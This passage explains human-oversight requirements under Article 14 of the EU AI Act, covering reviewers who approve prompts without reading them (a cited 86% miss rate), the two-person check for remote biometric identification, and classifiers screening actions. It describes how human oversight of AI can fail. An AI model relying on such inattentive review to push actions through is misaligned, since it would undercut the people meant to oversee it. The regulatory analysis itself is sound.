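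The harder case is a well-designed prompt that reviewers approve without reading. Article 14 mostly describes what people must be able to do, not what they do, and it sets no maximum miss rate. A company could argue that it had given its reviewers everything they needed. A regulator could reply that nobody can "effectively" oversee a system through hundreds of prompts a day, and a measured miss rate of 86% would support that.

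Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action in advance. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum are exempt from this rule. For other high-risk systems, a company could let a classifier screen individual actions, as long as people can still monitor, override and stop the system. The classifier could not replace those people, because Article 14 requires oversight by "natural persons".
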